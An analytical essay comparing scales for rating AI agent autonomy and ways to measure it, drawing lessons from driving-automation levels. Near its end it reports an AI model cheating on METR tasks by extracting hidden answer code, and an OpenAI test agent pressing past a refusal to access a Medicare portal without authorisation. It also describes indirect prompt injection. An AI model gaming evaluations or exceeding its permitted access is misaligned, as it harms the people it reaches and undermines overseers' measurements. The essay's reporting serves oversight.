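| Environment | No impact (the agent only observes) | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
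| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

For agents that do more than observe, every entry is a sum. If the three impacts count as 1, 2 and 3 and the three environments as 0, 1 and 2, then

E = impact + environment.

Adding ranks assumes that a step in impact counts as much as a step in environment. An agent with comprehensive control of a simulation therefore gets the same level, E.3, as one that has a small effect on the physical world. If the physical world counted as 3 instead of 2, the order of environments would be unchanged, but the second agent would move up to E.4. The nine combinations of impact and environment for these agents make 36 pairs. In nine of those pairs, one combination has the greater impact and the other has the more consequential environment. The order of impacts and the order of environments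 don't determine how any of these nine pairs should be ranked, but the matrix ties five of them and ranks the other four.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the matrix a heuristic and accept that the weights may need adjusting. The matrix is a reasonable first guess about risk, as long as nobody treats E.4 as twice E.2.

Other adaptations cover only one kind of work. *Data Agents* (2026) describes a scale from L0 to L5 for systems that work with data, from simple database chatbots to products marketed as autonomous "AI data scientists". Its levels track how "task dominance and responsibility" shift from people to the agent. The two need not shift together, because an agent may do the whole analysis while the analyst who signs the report remains responsible for it.

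*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also has six levels, which rank systems by the degree of human intervention in research. It warns that the levels do not by themselves measure intelligence or scientific merit. Level 4 systems run a research programme within a broad domain set by people, and Level 5 systems can identify important problems themselves. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has three levels for medical agents. At the first, a clinician confirms every decision. At the second, the agent breaks down tasks and uses tools on its own initiative, but a clinician reviews its output before acting on it. No current system fully achieves the third level.

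Readers can learn more about an agent from its level when the scale covers only one field, because two radiology agents at the same level have more in common than two agents at the same level that could be doing any kind of task. The grades for trains have a similar advantage.

### From approving actions to setting boundaries

In January 2026 Jim Reavis, chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, which develops security guidance, sketched six levels that deliberately resemble the SAE scheme. He presents them in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) for discussion, not as a finished proposal.

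At Level 0, the AI only gives advice. At Level 1, a person approves each action, and at Level 2, they approve a whole plan. At Level 3, people set boundaries, such as a spending limit of $1,000 or access to test systems but not live ones, and the agent asks for help when it reaches them. At Level 4, people monitor the agent and step in when something looks wrong. A Level 5 agent can set its own goals, which Reavis considers unsuitable for businesses today.

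From Level 1 to Level 4, people authorise the agent to act more broadly at each level. Level 5 adds a different attribute, the agent's ability to choose goals and perhaps modify its own behaviour. The levels also leave out how much each authorisation covers. An agent that may spend $10 at a time without asking is at Level 3, above an agent carrying out an approved plan to spend $1 million, which is at Level 2. Reavis recognises part of this problem when he says the risk at Level 3 depends heavily on the boundaries.

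He also insists that software must enforce the boundaries, so an organisation can't make an agent Level 3 just by saying it is. A policy that an agent may change only test systems is meaningless if the software also lets it change live ones.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a shorter scale, which Lassiter and Bent also reproduce. From lowest to highest level, the system may only recommend an action, carry it out if a person approves, carry it out unless a person stops it, or act entirely on its own. These are four of the steps that Sheridan and Verplank described for underwater vehicles in 1978, in the same order. If the person does nothing, the system acts at the two higher levels but not at the two lower ones.

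### The scales side by side

In the table, "anyone" means that the definitions of the levels do not depend on a particular assessor.

| Scale | What rises with the level | Who assigns it | Is a domain part of the level? | Type of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 1–5 | The AI's share in leading the work | Anyone | No | Ordinal |
| Mitchell and colleagues, five levels | The model's control of the program | Anyone who can read the software | No | Ordinal, with a doubtful step between router and tool call |
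| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, A.0–A.5 | Tasks done independently, with less oversight | Anyone | Only from A.4 | Ordinal at the ends, doubtful between A.3 and A.4; full profiles form a partial order |
| Feng and colleagues, L1–L5 | Freedom from user involvement | The developer, with a certifier to check | No, but it is part of the certificate | Ordinal for what the agent asks of its user |
| *Data Agents*, L0–L5 | The agent's dominance and responsibility | Anyone | The whole scale is for data work | Ordinal if the two rise together |
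| *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 0–5 | Freedom from human intervention | Anyone | The whole scale is for science | Ordinal |
| Reavis, 0–5 | Breadth of authorisation | The organisation using the agent | Yes, as boundaries at Level 3 | Ordinal up to Level 4; Level 5 adds another attribute |
| OECD, four levels | The system's freedom to act without approval | Anyone | No | Ordinal |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, AAI-0 to AAI-4 | Scores on several tests | Whoever runs the tests | Partly, as the number of domains required | Ordered categories based on numerical scores |

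Every scale in the table orders its levels by some property, so calling these schemes nominal would be no more accurate than calling the SAE levels nominal. None of the role-based scales defines the distance between its levels, so averaging the autonomy levels of a company's agents would be as meaningless as averaging the SAE levels of the vehicles in a fleet.

### One coding assistant on three scales

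A coding assistant might work in its own copy of a company's software, where it edits files and writes and runs code without asking. It contacts a developer only when it is ready to merge its changes into the version everyone uses.

This agent is L4 for Feng and colleagues because its user only approves consequential actions. It is Level 3 on Reavis's scale because it acts freely within a boundary and asks when it reaches the edge. It is a "fully autonomous agent" in Mitchell and colleagues' table because it creates and executes new code, and they say nobody should develop agents of this kind.

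The last placement depends on the definition used. In their text, Mitchell and colleagues describe fully autonomous agents as able to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". If the separate copy reliably confines the assistant, the assistant does not fit that description, although it still fits the table's definition. A company that wanted to follow their recommendation would need to know which definition applies.

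Different numbers for one agent could be harmless if the scales still put any two agents in the same order, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do with temperatures. An agent that handles refunds can serve as a comparison with the assistant. It has three fixed functions (looking up an order, paying a refund and refusing one) and runs until no requests are left. Staff can read its log and switch it off, but it never prompts them for input.

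| Scale | Coding assistant | Refund agent | Which is higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | L4 | L5 | Refund agent |
| Reavis | Level 3 | Level 4 | Refund agent |
| Mitchell and colleagues, by their table | Fully autonomous agent | Multi-step agent | Coding assistant |

No conversion table can reconcile these scales, because they rank the two agents in different orders. The refund agent ranks higher when autonomy means needing less from people, and the coding assistant ranks higher when it means having more control over what the program does. A rule that required stricter checks for "more autonomous" agents would apply to a different agent depending on the scale.

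Even one scale can give the coding assistant two levels. The OECD's categories describe how a system comes to take an action, so the assistant is "human-in-the-loop" for merging and at one of the two higher levels for editing. Reavis asks whether a system should have a single level or one for each capability, but doesn't answer. For the assistant, separate levels for editing and merging would be more informative than a single compromise level.

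### Levels or dimensions?

*Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) argues that fixed categories, whether ordinal or nominal, are insufficient on their own because they assume that the relationship between people and a system stays the same. One model can summarise articles in the morning and support a doctor's decisions in the afternoon. Retraining or new data can change how a system behaves without anyone reclassifying it. In a network of agents, authority can move from one agent to another while they work.

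How people use a system can also change while its official category stays the same. Engin and Hand point to credit-scoring tools that began as "decision support" but came to make the decisions in practice, as human reviewers increasingly deferred to them.

One proposal is to track three dimensions instead: who makes the decisions, how far the system operates without intervention, and how responsibility is distributed. A fraud detector may run without supervision but only flag suspicious payments for a person to review. If its owner lets it decline payments automatically, its decision authority rises, but a scale that ranked only supervision would give it the same level as before.

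Engin and Hand would keep categories but define them by adjustable thresholds on these dimensions. Their example is body mass index, where doctors use thresholds of 25 and 30 to define "overweight" and "obese". An organisation might similarly set a threshold at the point where staff can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples. Engin and Hand warn against moving thresholds too often, since changing rules create uncertainty.

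The comparison with body mass index is weaker than it looks, because decision authority has no unit. The index is weight divided by the square of height, and both have units, so a threshold of 25 means the same thing in every clinic. Engin and Hand suggest tracking how often doctors override a diagnostic system, but that rate can fall because doctors have become too trusting or because the system has improved. They acknowledge that the dimensions are hard to quantify. Until someone does so, each dimension is probably just another ordinal scale, though three scales still show which attribute has changed better than one does.

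The case for simple levels is that rules need a manageable number of categories. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without gradations, regulators may apply the same standards to very different agents, which would burden harmless ones or leave dangerous ones with too little oversight. In Reavis's example, the head of a business unit might approve a Level 1 agent, while Level 3 would need a review board and Level 4 would need executives to accept the risk in writing. Reviews might be yearly at Level 1 and weekly at Level 4. A company can run four approval procedures, but it can't run a separate one for every combination of scores on three dimensions.

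Reavis estimates from conversations and industry surveys that most organisations using agents have no formal classification. If he is right, even a rough scale could help them. His claim that regulators, insurers and consumers all understand the SAE levels is less convincing, given how many drivers misjudge what cars can do.

Proportionate rules work only if the level tracks what they are meant to control. Reavis accepts that autonomy alone does not determine risk, and suggests a matrix of autonomy levels and capabilities. An agent that can move money might need approval for each transaction at Level 1, and limits on amounts and recipients at Level 3. He also considers automatically dropping an agent from Level 3 to Level 1 when something looks wrong. Engin and Hand would keep the risk tiers of the EU's AI Act as a baseline and track the dimensions within each tier.

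The two sides are therefore closer than the words "levels" and "dimensions" suggest. They still disagree about how many numbers an agent needs and how often someone should update them. As the coding assistant shows, the argument for dimensions is strong against giving an agent one permanent level. It is weaker against assigning a level to one kind of action in one environment and reassessing it whenever the agent or the environment changes, as Feng and colleagues propose for their certificates.

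But renewing a certificate after such changes would not catch every shift that worries Engin and Hand. Suppose that in January a developer reads every code change before approving it, but by June approves them all without reading them. The assistant has the same model, tools and environment, so its certificate is still valid and it is still L4, even though nobody checks its work any more. Only records of how the developer uses the assistant could show this.

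## Can the autonomy of an AI agent be measured?

A developer who labels an agent L4 is describing a plan for how people will use it. Measuring how much freedom the agent has in practice requires evidence, which researchers have sought in the software that runs it, in its behaviour, and in the way people supervise it.

### Reading the code

An agent consists of a language model and the ordinary software that sends it instructions and runs its tools. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score this software without running the agent, which is cheaper and safer than testing it on a live task. They tried the method on existing applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents.

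They score five attributes. The first two concern the agent's possible impact, and the other three concern oversight.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Specific tools | Any code the agent writes |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host computer | The internet and the host computer |
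| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | Flexible sequence with a maximum length | Flexible sequence with no maximum |
| Human involvement | Agent always consults the user | Agent consults the user about when to stop | Agent never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

A researcher can often determine an agent's autonomy score from a single setting. For example, AutoGen's setting for human input has the values "always", "terminate" and "never".

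Three researchers scored ten applications and agreed on consensus scores. Eight applications were in the highest category for actions, and seven were in the highest category for human involvement. Agreement between the researchers, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.64 overall and ranged from 0.30 for actions to 0.67 for orchestration.

The kappa of 0.30 for actions makes agreement look worse than it was. Eight applications fell in one category and two in another, so if individual ratings followed the same distribution as the consensus, two researchers would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of comparisons. A kappa of 0.30 would then mean that they agreed about 78% of the time. By the same calculation, the kappa of 0.65 for human involvement would mean about 84%.

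Some consensus scores appear to conflict with the scoring guide. Two applications, Dream Team and GraphRag_Ollama, each run one sub-agent that needs a person and others that never consult one. The guide puts such a mixture in the middle category, but Dream Team received the highest score for human involvement and GraphRag_Ollama the lowest.

Without weights for the five attributes, the scores give only a partial order, as levels and domains do for driving features. This order ranks 18 of the 45 pairs of applications, ties 2 and leaves 25 unranked. GPT-Academic and AutoTx are unranked because GPT-Academic scores higher on actions, environment and orchestration but always consults its user, which AutoTx never does.

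Code inspection improves on a declaration because an outsider can repeat it and a different design produces a different score. But Cihon and colleagues point out that it misses how an agent's behaviour changes in response to its users. They also ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click. Their three categories for human involvement don't answer this question.

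### Inferring a level from behaviour

Often nobody outside the company that built a system can read its code. In *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, Pittman (2024) proposes a way to infer a system's level of autonomy from its visible actions alone. One use he has in mind is military, since a force that encounters an unfamiliar machine wouldn't have access to its design documents.

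The method needs a table of the actions a human operator would take, such as turning left at a certain speed and angle. An observer records the system's actions and keeps those that also appear in the table. If the two sets of actions match, an algorithm calculates the edit distance between them, which is the number of edits needed to change one sequence into the other. For example, changing "left, left, right" into "left, right, right" takes one substitution. Pittman converts the distance into a score from 0 to 5.9, and the score into a minimum SAE level, so a system that behaves less like a human gets a higher level.

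Pittman presents this as theory, without data. He also gives no formula for converting an edit distance, which can keep growing as the drive gets longer, into a score that cannot exceed 5.9.

The bigger problem is the assumption that unusual behaviour indicates autonomy. A Level 4 car that imitated a good human driver perfectly would have a distance of zero and a minimum level of 1. A drunk person driving an ordinary car might score much higher. The supervised Level 2 car and the Level 4 car that drove identically for an hour in the earlier example would get the same score.

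Pittman has a good reason to want such a measure, because a system in operation may act with more or less autonomy than its designer stated. But autonomy depends on what people do as well as what the system does. The recipient of an email usually can't tell whether a person approved it before an agent sent it.

### Watching how people use an agent

An agent's provider can see more of this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from its coding agent, Claude Code, and from its public API, through which other companies build products on Claude models. The Claude Code records cover whole sessions, while the API data consist of 998,481 separate tool calls, single actions such as running code or sending a message.

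In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause.

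Minutes form a ratio scale, but an agent that works for twice as long doesn't necessarily have twice the autonomy. Anthropic offers a mode in which one of its models produces output 2.5 times as fast. A 50-minute turn could take as little as 20 minutes in this mode, even though the user gave the agent the same job and freedom.

Approvals and interruptions are closer to what people usually mean by autonomy. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 used it in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

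So experienced users grant more autonomy if autonomy means acting without permission, but less if it means working without interruption. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching for trouble. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Not every interruption is a form of oversight, either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

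The API records show a similar pattern. People were involved in some way in 87% of the tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for highly complex ones. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

Claude also rated the autonomy of each API action from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the ratings for groups of similar actions. Trading cryptocurrency scored 7.7, sending meeting reminders 7.6 and retrieving patient records 3.2. Anthropic gave Claude no strict criteria for each number and treats the scores as comparative. But averaging assumes that the steps between ratings are equal, as it does with SAE levels. If they are unequal, cryptocurrency trading and meeting reminders could easily swap places. The share of actions rated above a given number, such as 6, would not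 depend on the size of the steps.

### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic uses such a share in its prototype R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) Claude performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as one of three kinds of information the public needs, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its computing power.

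The scale comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI listed more than 60 AI research tasks, such as monitoring a training run, and rated how far current systems automate each one. Anthropic calls the ratings "automation levels", or ALs.

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People don't use AI |
| AL1 | AI occasionally helps, for example with looking things up, but doesn't change how the work is done |
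| AL2, "assists" | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly directs the work and reviews everything |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts under close direction; a person makes the decisions and combines the parts |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5, "autonomous" | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

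Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Mint describes AL5 as work without any human in the loop, which is stricter than Epoch AI's "little or no" involvement. A task that needed a minute of a person's time could therefore be AL5 for Epoch AI and AL4 for Anthropic. This difference would not change the share at or above AL4.

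A share at or above a level needs only an ordinal scale. Let S₁ be the share of work at AL1 or above, S₂ the share at AL2 or above, and so on. Renumbering the levels leaves these shares unchanged as long as the order stays the same. The mean level, by contrast, is

mean = d₁S₁ + d₂S₂ + d₃S₃ + d₄S₄ + d₅S₅

where AL0 counts as zero, d₁ is the size of the step from AL0 to AL1, and so on. Anyone who averages the usual numerals sets every step to 1.

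Suppose Lab A has 26% of its work at AL4, 64% at AL3 and 10% at AL2, which is consistent with Anthropic's rounded figures, and an invented Lab B has all its work at AL3. If the steps between levels are equal, Lab A has the higher mean, 3.16 to 3. If the step from AL2 to AL3 is four times as large as the others, Lab B has the higher mean, 6 to 5.86. The shares at each level do not depend on the size of the steps. Lab A has more work at AL4 (26% to none) and Lab B has more at AL3 or above (100% to 90%), so which lab is "more automated" depends on which threshold matters to the person asking.

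### What the 26% depends on

Calculating a share also requires a way to count work. If a lab has ten tasks and AI leads two of them, the share is 20%. If someone splits one of those two into three smaller tasks, AI leads four out of twelve, or 33%, although the work is the same. Weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them would avoid this, but those hours shrink as AI takes over, so the most automated tasks would count for less and less.

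The rise from under 1% to 26% means that a good deal of work crossed the AL4 threshold in six months, not that Claude became 26 times as autonomous. If much of the work was just below AL4 in February, a modest change could have moved it across.

The ratings are also uncertain. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". A person's review of everything an agent produces could count as reviewing at AL2 or approving at AL4, depending on who directs the work. Anthropic's own models rated its work from Slack messages and other internal records. They may misjudge the work of a similar model, and the records may omit checks that people didn't write down. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

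Anthropic could have people rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing the models' answers and report the agreement, as Cihon and colleagues did for their scores. Asking staff for a general impression would be less useful. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, cites evidence that similar surveys rarely give well-calibrated answers.

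METR later examined AI research at Anthropic from inside the company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's work on research.

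This estimate can't confirm the 26%, because speed and autonomy are different. An AI that instantly answers questions could greatly speed up researchers who still make every decision, while one that leads many minor tasks might speed up research very little. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests tracking other quantities, including how researchers spend their time and how a company divides its research spending between people and machines. Averages of hours and dollars are meaningful, though they too are only indirect evidence of autonomy.

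Anthropic's oversight figures give some of the detail that the term "supervises" leaves out at AL4. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked their actions in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed their activity afterwards and referred about 50 high-priority cases a week to people, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. These figures exclude corrections by the researchers using the agents, so they can't show how closely people supervised the work.

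### A measure with hours and a zero

METR is best known for its time horizon, which estimates how long a task an AI model can complete. METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

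Here P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A time horizon is measured in hours and has a true zero, so one horizon can be twice another. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI chose the index's scores of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. Like Celsius, the index is at most an interval scale, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more capability than a score of 130.

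The time horizon measures how capable an agent is, not how much freedom it has. The hours are how long a person would need to do the task, and the model may finish much sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* blurs this distinction by reporting that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours. An operator could require a model with a 16-hour horizon to ask permission before every action, or let one with a two-minute horizon run all night without supervision.

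Anthropic compares METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with its own figure of about 42 minutes for the longest turns in Claude Code. It warns that the two aren't directly comparable, but concludes that together they suggest people give models less autonomy than the models can handle. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. If Claude can finish a task in 40 minutes that takes a human five hours, both figures could describe the same task. Anthropic has better evidence from its internal sessions, where success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

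Units don't make a measurement precise, either. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
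|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same attempts. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, which helps explain the very wide interval in the middle row. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

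Counting cheating as failure makes sense when measuring capability, because a model that copies the answer has not shown that it can do the task. But cheating is also relevant to autonomy, because the model acted outside the limits it was given. Neither an approval setting nor a time horizon records this, but a separate cheating rate would.

### Which measures track freedom?

Cronbach and Meehl's approach to construct validity suggests a way to compare these measures. If a measure reflects how much freedom people give an agent, it should rise when they supervise less and stay the same when only the model's speed or ability changes. The table applies this test to four changes to a coding assistant, with everything else held constant. The entries are predictions from how each measure works, not experimental results.

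| Change | Code score | Length of turns | AL rating | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer removes the need for approval | Rises | Unclear, because waiting for approval may count | May rise | Same |
| The user keeps approving but stops reading | Same | Same or shorter | Rises only if the records show it | Same |
| The model becomes faster | Same | Shorter | Same | Same |
| The model becomes more capable | Same | Longer or shorter | May rise | Rises |

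The code score does best, missing only the user who stops reading, like the developer in the earlier example who read every change in January and none by June. Automatic approval would show up in usage records, but this developer still clicks "approve" each time, so even the approval rate would stay the same. The time between each request and the click might reveal the change, especially if the developer began approving hundreds of lines of code within a second or two. Another test would be to insert a few deliberate errors and count how many the developer catches.

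## Which lessons carry over from driving to AI agents?

Sean Falconer of the software company Confluent, writing in VentureBeat, calls the SAE levels perhaps the most successful framework for classifying autonomy. He thinks they work because they specify who is responsible for what, and under which conditions, rather than how clever a system is. Reavis, who based his six levels for agents on them, values them mainly because controls can become stricter as the level rises.

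Falconer also sees a limit to the comparison. An agent's "road" is the whole internet, he writes, and nobody has yet worked out what an operational design domain (ODD) would be for it. Other critics object more to levels in general than to the comparison with cars. Engin and Hand's argument against fixed categories, for example, would apply equally to a scale that wasn't based on driving.

Neither Falconer nor Reavis checks whether each part of the SAE standard applies to AI agents, so most of the conclusions below are inferences from the SAE definitions and from how agents work.

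### Say what the levels rank

The easiest lesson to adopt is to name the attribute being ranked, which the word "autonomy" does not do. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because researchers first used it for systems that decide independently and self-sufficiently, while some cars rely on outside systems for data. Another reason is that autonomy in law means self-government, and even the most advanced driving system obeys its users' commands. Most agent scales use the word, although an agent that calls other companies' services to carry out a user's request is not autonomous in either sense.

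Falconer considers an agent that sorts files in one folder less autonomous than one that does complex work across the internet, even if people supervise both equally closely. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by the user's involvement, so they would put both agents at the same level. Falconer draws on a framework for drones and robots from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which rates independence from people, mission complexity and environmental complexity on separate axes. Either usage is fine if the scale states which of these properties it ranks, which is no harder to do for agents than for cars.

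### Label functions instead of products

Reavis leaves open whether one agent can have several levels. Under the SAE approach it can, because each level applies to a function.

This also leaves little reason to use fractional levels. An agent that pays small invoices by itself and asks about large ones has two payment functions, separated by the amount, rather than one function at Level 2.5. A person has a definite duty in each. The SAE ban on fractional levels therefore suits agents too, wherever a duty passes from one party to another. A bookkeeper who hears that the agent "mostly" asks first cannot tell whether the next payment is waiting for approval. Fractions are harmless in a figure such as the share of a company's tasks that AI leads, since nobody's duty depends on it.

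But an agent's functions are harder to separate than a car's. From the user's point of view, a car's features engage one after another. An agent may use several functions at once and pass information between them. Suppose an agent may read every customer's file and may also send routine emails without approval. Each permission looks reasonable by itself, but together they allow the agent to email one customer's details to another. An agent therefore needs limits on what may pass between its functions, as well as a label for each function.

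### Publish the domain, as far as anyone can list it

Falconer compares the internet to a road for AI agents and worries that this road keeps changing. Websites get new designs overnight, services close, and the norms of online communities shift. Engineers can describe road types and weather in a standard vocabulary, but no comparable list exists for everything an agent might encounter.

An agent's domain may be easier to control than a car's in one respect, because an organisation can choose which accounts, folders and tools an agent may use, whereas a carmaker cannot choose the weather. The organisation can list what is allowed and exclude everything else, as engineers do when they write an ODD in the restrictive mode. Falconer similarly recommends limiting agents to "bounded problems", with a defined set of tools, data sources and actions. Reavis describes software that could enforce such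 a list by checking each proposed action and then allowing it, blocking and logging it, or referring it to a person.

The list cannot cover the content that arrives through the permitted tools. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, warns that a web search can add text to an agent's prompt. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in material that the agent will read, which is called indirect prompt injection. Faded lane markings may confuse a car, but they do not change its destination. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) says that agents will also deal with agents that belong to customers, suppliers and unknown outsiders. A published domain can therefore specify an agent's permissions exactly, but its operating conditions only approximately.

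Driving also has the advantage that everyone knows roughly what a typically skilled driver can do, and the definition of Level 5 relies on this. No one person is typically skilled at everything people ask of agents, from bookkeeping to programming to nursing. The top level of a general agent scale can therefore specify that no person is involved, but not how well the agent has to work. A scale for one field could set that standard. Bookkeeping, for instance, has professional exams and established practice to compare an agent with.

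### Who handles a failure when stopping is not enough?

SAE International uses the level to show who performs the fallback, and an agent's label should likewise name whoever handles failures. The idea that the system can usually reduce the risk by stopping carries over poorly to agents.

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. If it has sent a client the wrong price, the client may already be acting on it. If it is stopped partway through moving a database to a new system, the database may be in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never started. The effects of an agent's actions can also spread after it stops, whereas a parked car rarely goes on causing new harm. This difference is one of degree, since stopping a car doesn't undo a collision either, and the standard recognises that stopping in place carries its own risks.

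Agents have the compensating advantage that they can usually wait overnight for an answer, as long as they ask before they act, whereas a car at 100 km/h cannot wait ten minutes.

For agents, it is therefore more useful to ask which actions someone can reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) tells organisations to make sure that they can reverse an agent's actions where necessary and interrupt the agent while it works. Reavis suggests saving checkpoints to which people can return. The answer varies by action:

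| Action | What someone can do after a mistake | Where the main safeguard belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a meeting | Restore the old time | After the action |
| Deleting a file | Restore it while a backup exists | After the action, until the backup expires |
| Sending a message | Send a correction | Before the action, such as approval or a ten-minute delay |

The standard's failure mitigation strategy transfers better. SAE International uses this term for an optional vehicle function, separate from the fallback, that brings the car to a controlled stop if a Level 3 user ignores the request to intervene or the automated driving system can no longer control the car. The counterpart for an agent would be a switch outside the agent that cancels its passwords and permissions. Telling the agent to stop is less reliable, because a malfunctioning agent may not follow the instruction.

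### Roles that change within a session

People can change roles when they use an AI agent, just as they can in a car. A user might approve every step an agent takes at nine o'clock and let it run alone at ten. Similarly, a passenger might become the driver when the car leaves a freeway on which a Level 4 feature was driving. SAE International notes that people may take on the roles in varying sequences during a single trip.

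More importantly, the SAE roles do not overlap, whereas several people can share responsibility for one agent at once. One may edit its plan while another approves its purchases. Feng and colleagues point out that the user may also be an agent, which uses a second agent while a person uses the first. If an AI travel agent asks a payment agent to buy a ticket, "the user approved the payment" may mean only that one program agreed to another's proposal. A label should use the words "a person approves" if a person must approve.

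Changes of role between user and system also need rules. The standard defines when a driving system must disengage at the user's request and when it may delay. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent should respond when its user wants to take over. This could matter a great deal if the agent is halfway through changing a set of records.

### The Medicare portal

The standard's treatment of domain limits is particularly relevant to agents that leave their authorised scope. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver decides where a feature is suitable, while Level 3 and 4 features are designed to enforce their own ODDs. This requirement is part of the definition of Levels 3 and 4, not a safety rule, so if a manufacturer did not design a feature to enforce its limits, the feature is not Level 3 or 4.

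In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was in an internal test, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* (2026). Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that it requested certain data, was refused and continued anyway. It obtained non-public aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and said that its models "took actions we did not intend" (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

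Feng and colleagues give an example of a similar situation, in which a research agent meets a paywall and notifies its user, who decides the agent can skip the article. An agent with an enforced domain would have treated the refusal in Australia as a boundary and either asked someone or done without the data.

According to OpenAI's statement, the access was outside the scope the company intended, but it is unclear from the statement whether any software was supposed to keep the agent within that scope. A limit that exists only as an intention is like the freeway-only limit in the owner's manual for adaptive cruise control, which can work because a driver is watching. Nobody seems to have been watching the agent closely enough to intervene, since OpenAI discovered the access about eight weeks later, on 11 August, while reviewing its models' activity.

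If that is right, neither a person nor the system was enforcing the domain. This is an inference from news reports, which do not fully describe the test's safeguards. No SAE level fits such an arrangement, because the standard always assigns enforcement to one or the other. The fact that the test was internal does little to justify the arrangement, because the agent was in contact with real government websites, and when a carmaker tests a prototype on public roads, a test driver supervises it.

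OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this enabled OpenAI to notify the state of New South Wales within 48 hours of another improper access, Infobae reports. In the Medicare case, 30 days passed between the discovery and the notice. The alarm is an improvement, but it is closer to supervision than to the enforced boundaries that Reavis calls for, because the agent in New South Wales had already got in.

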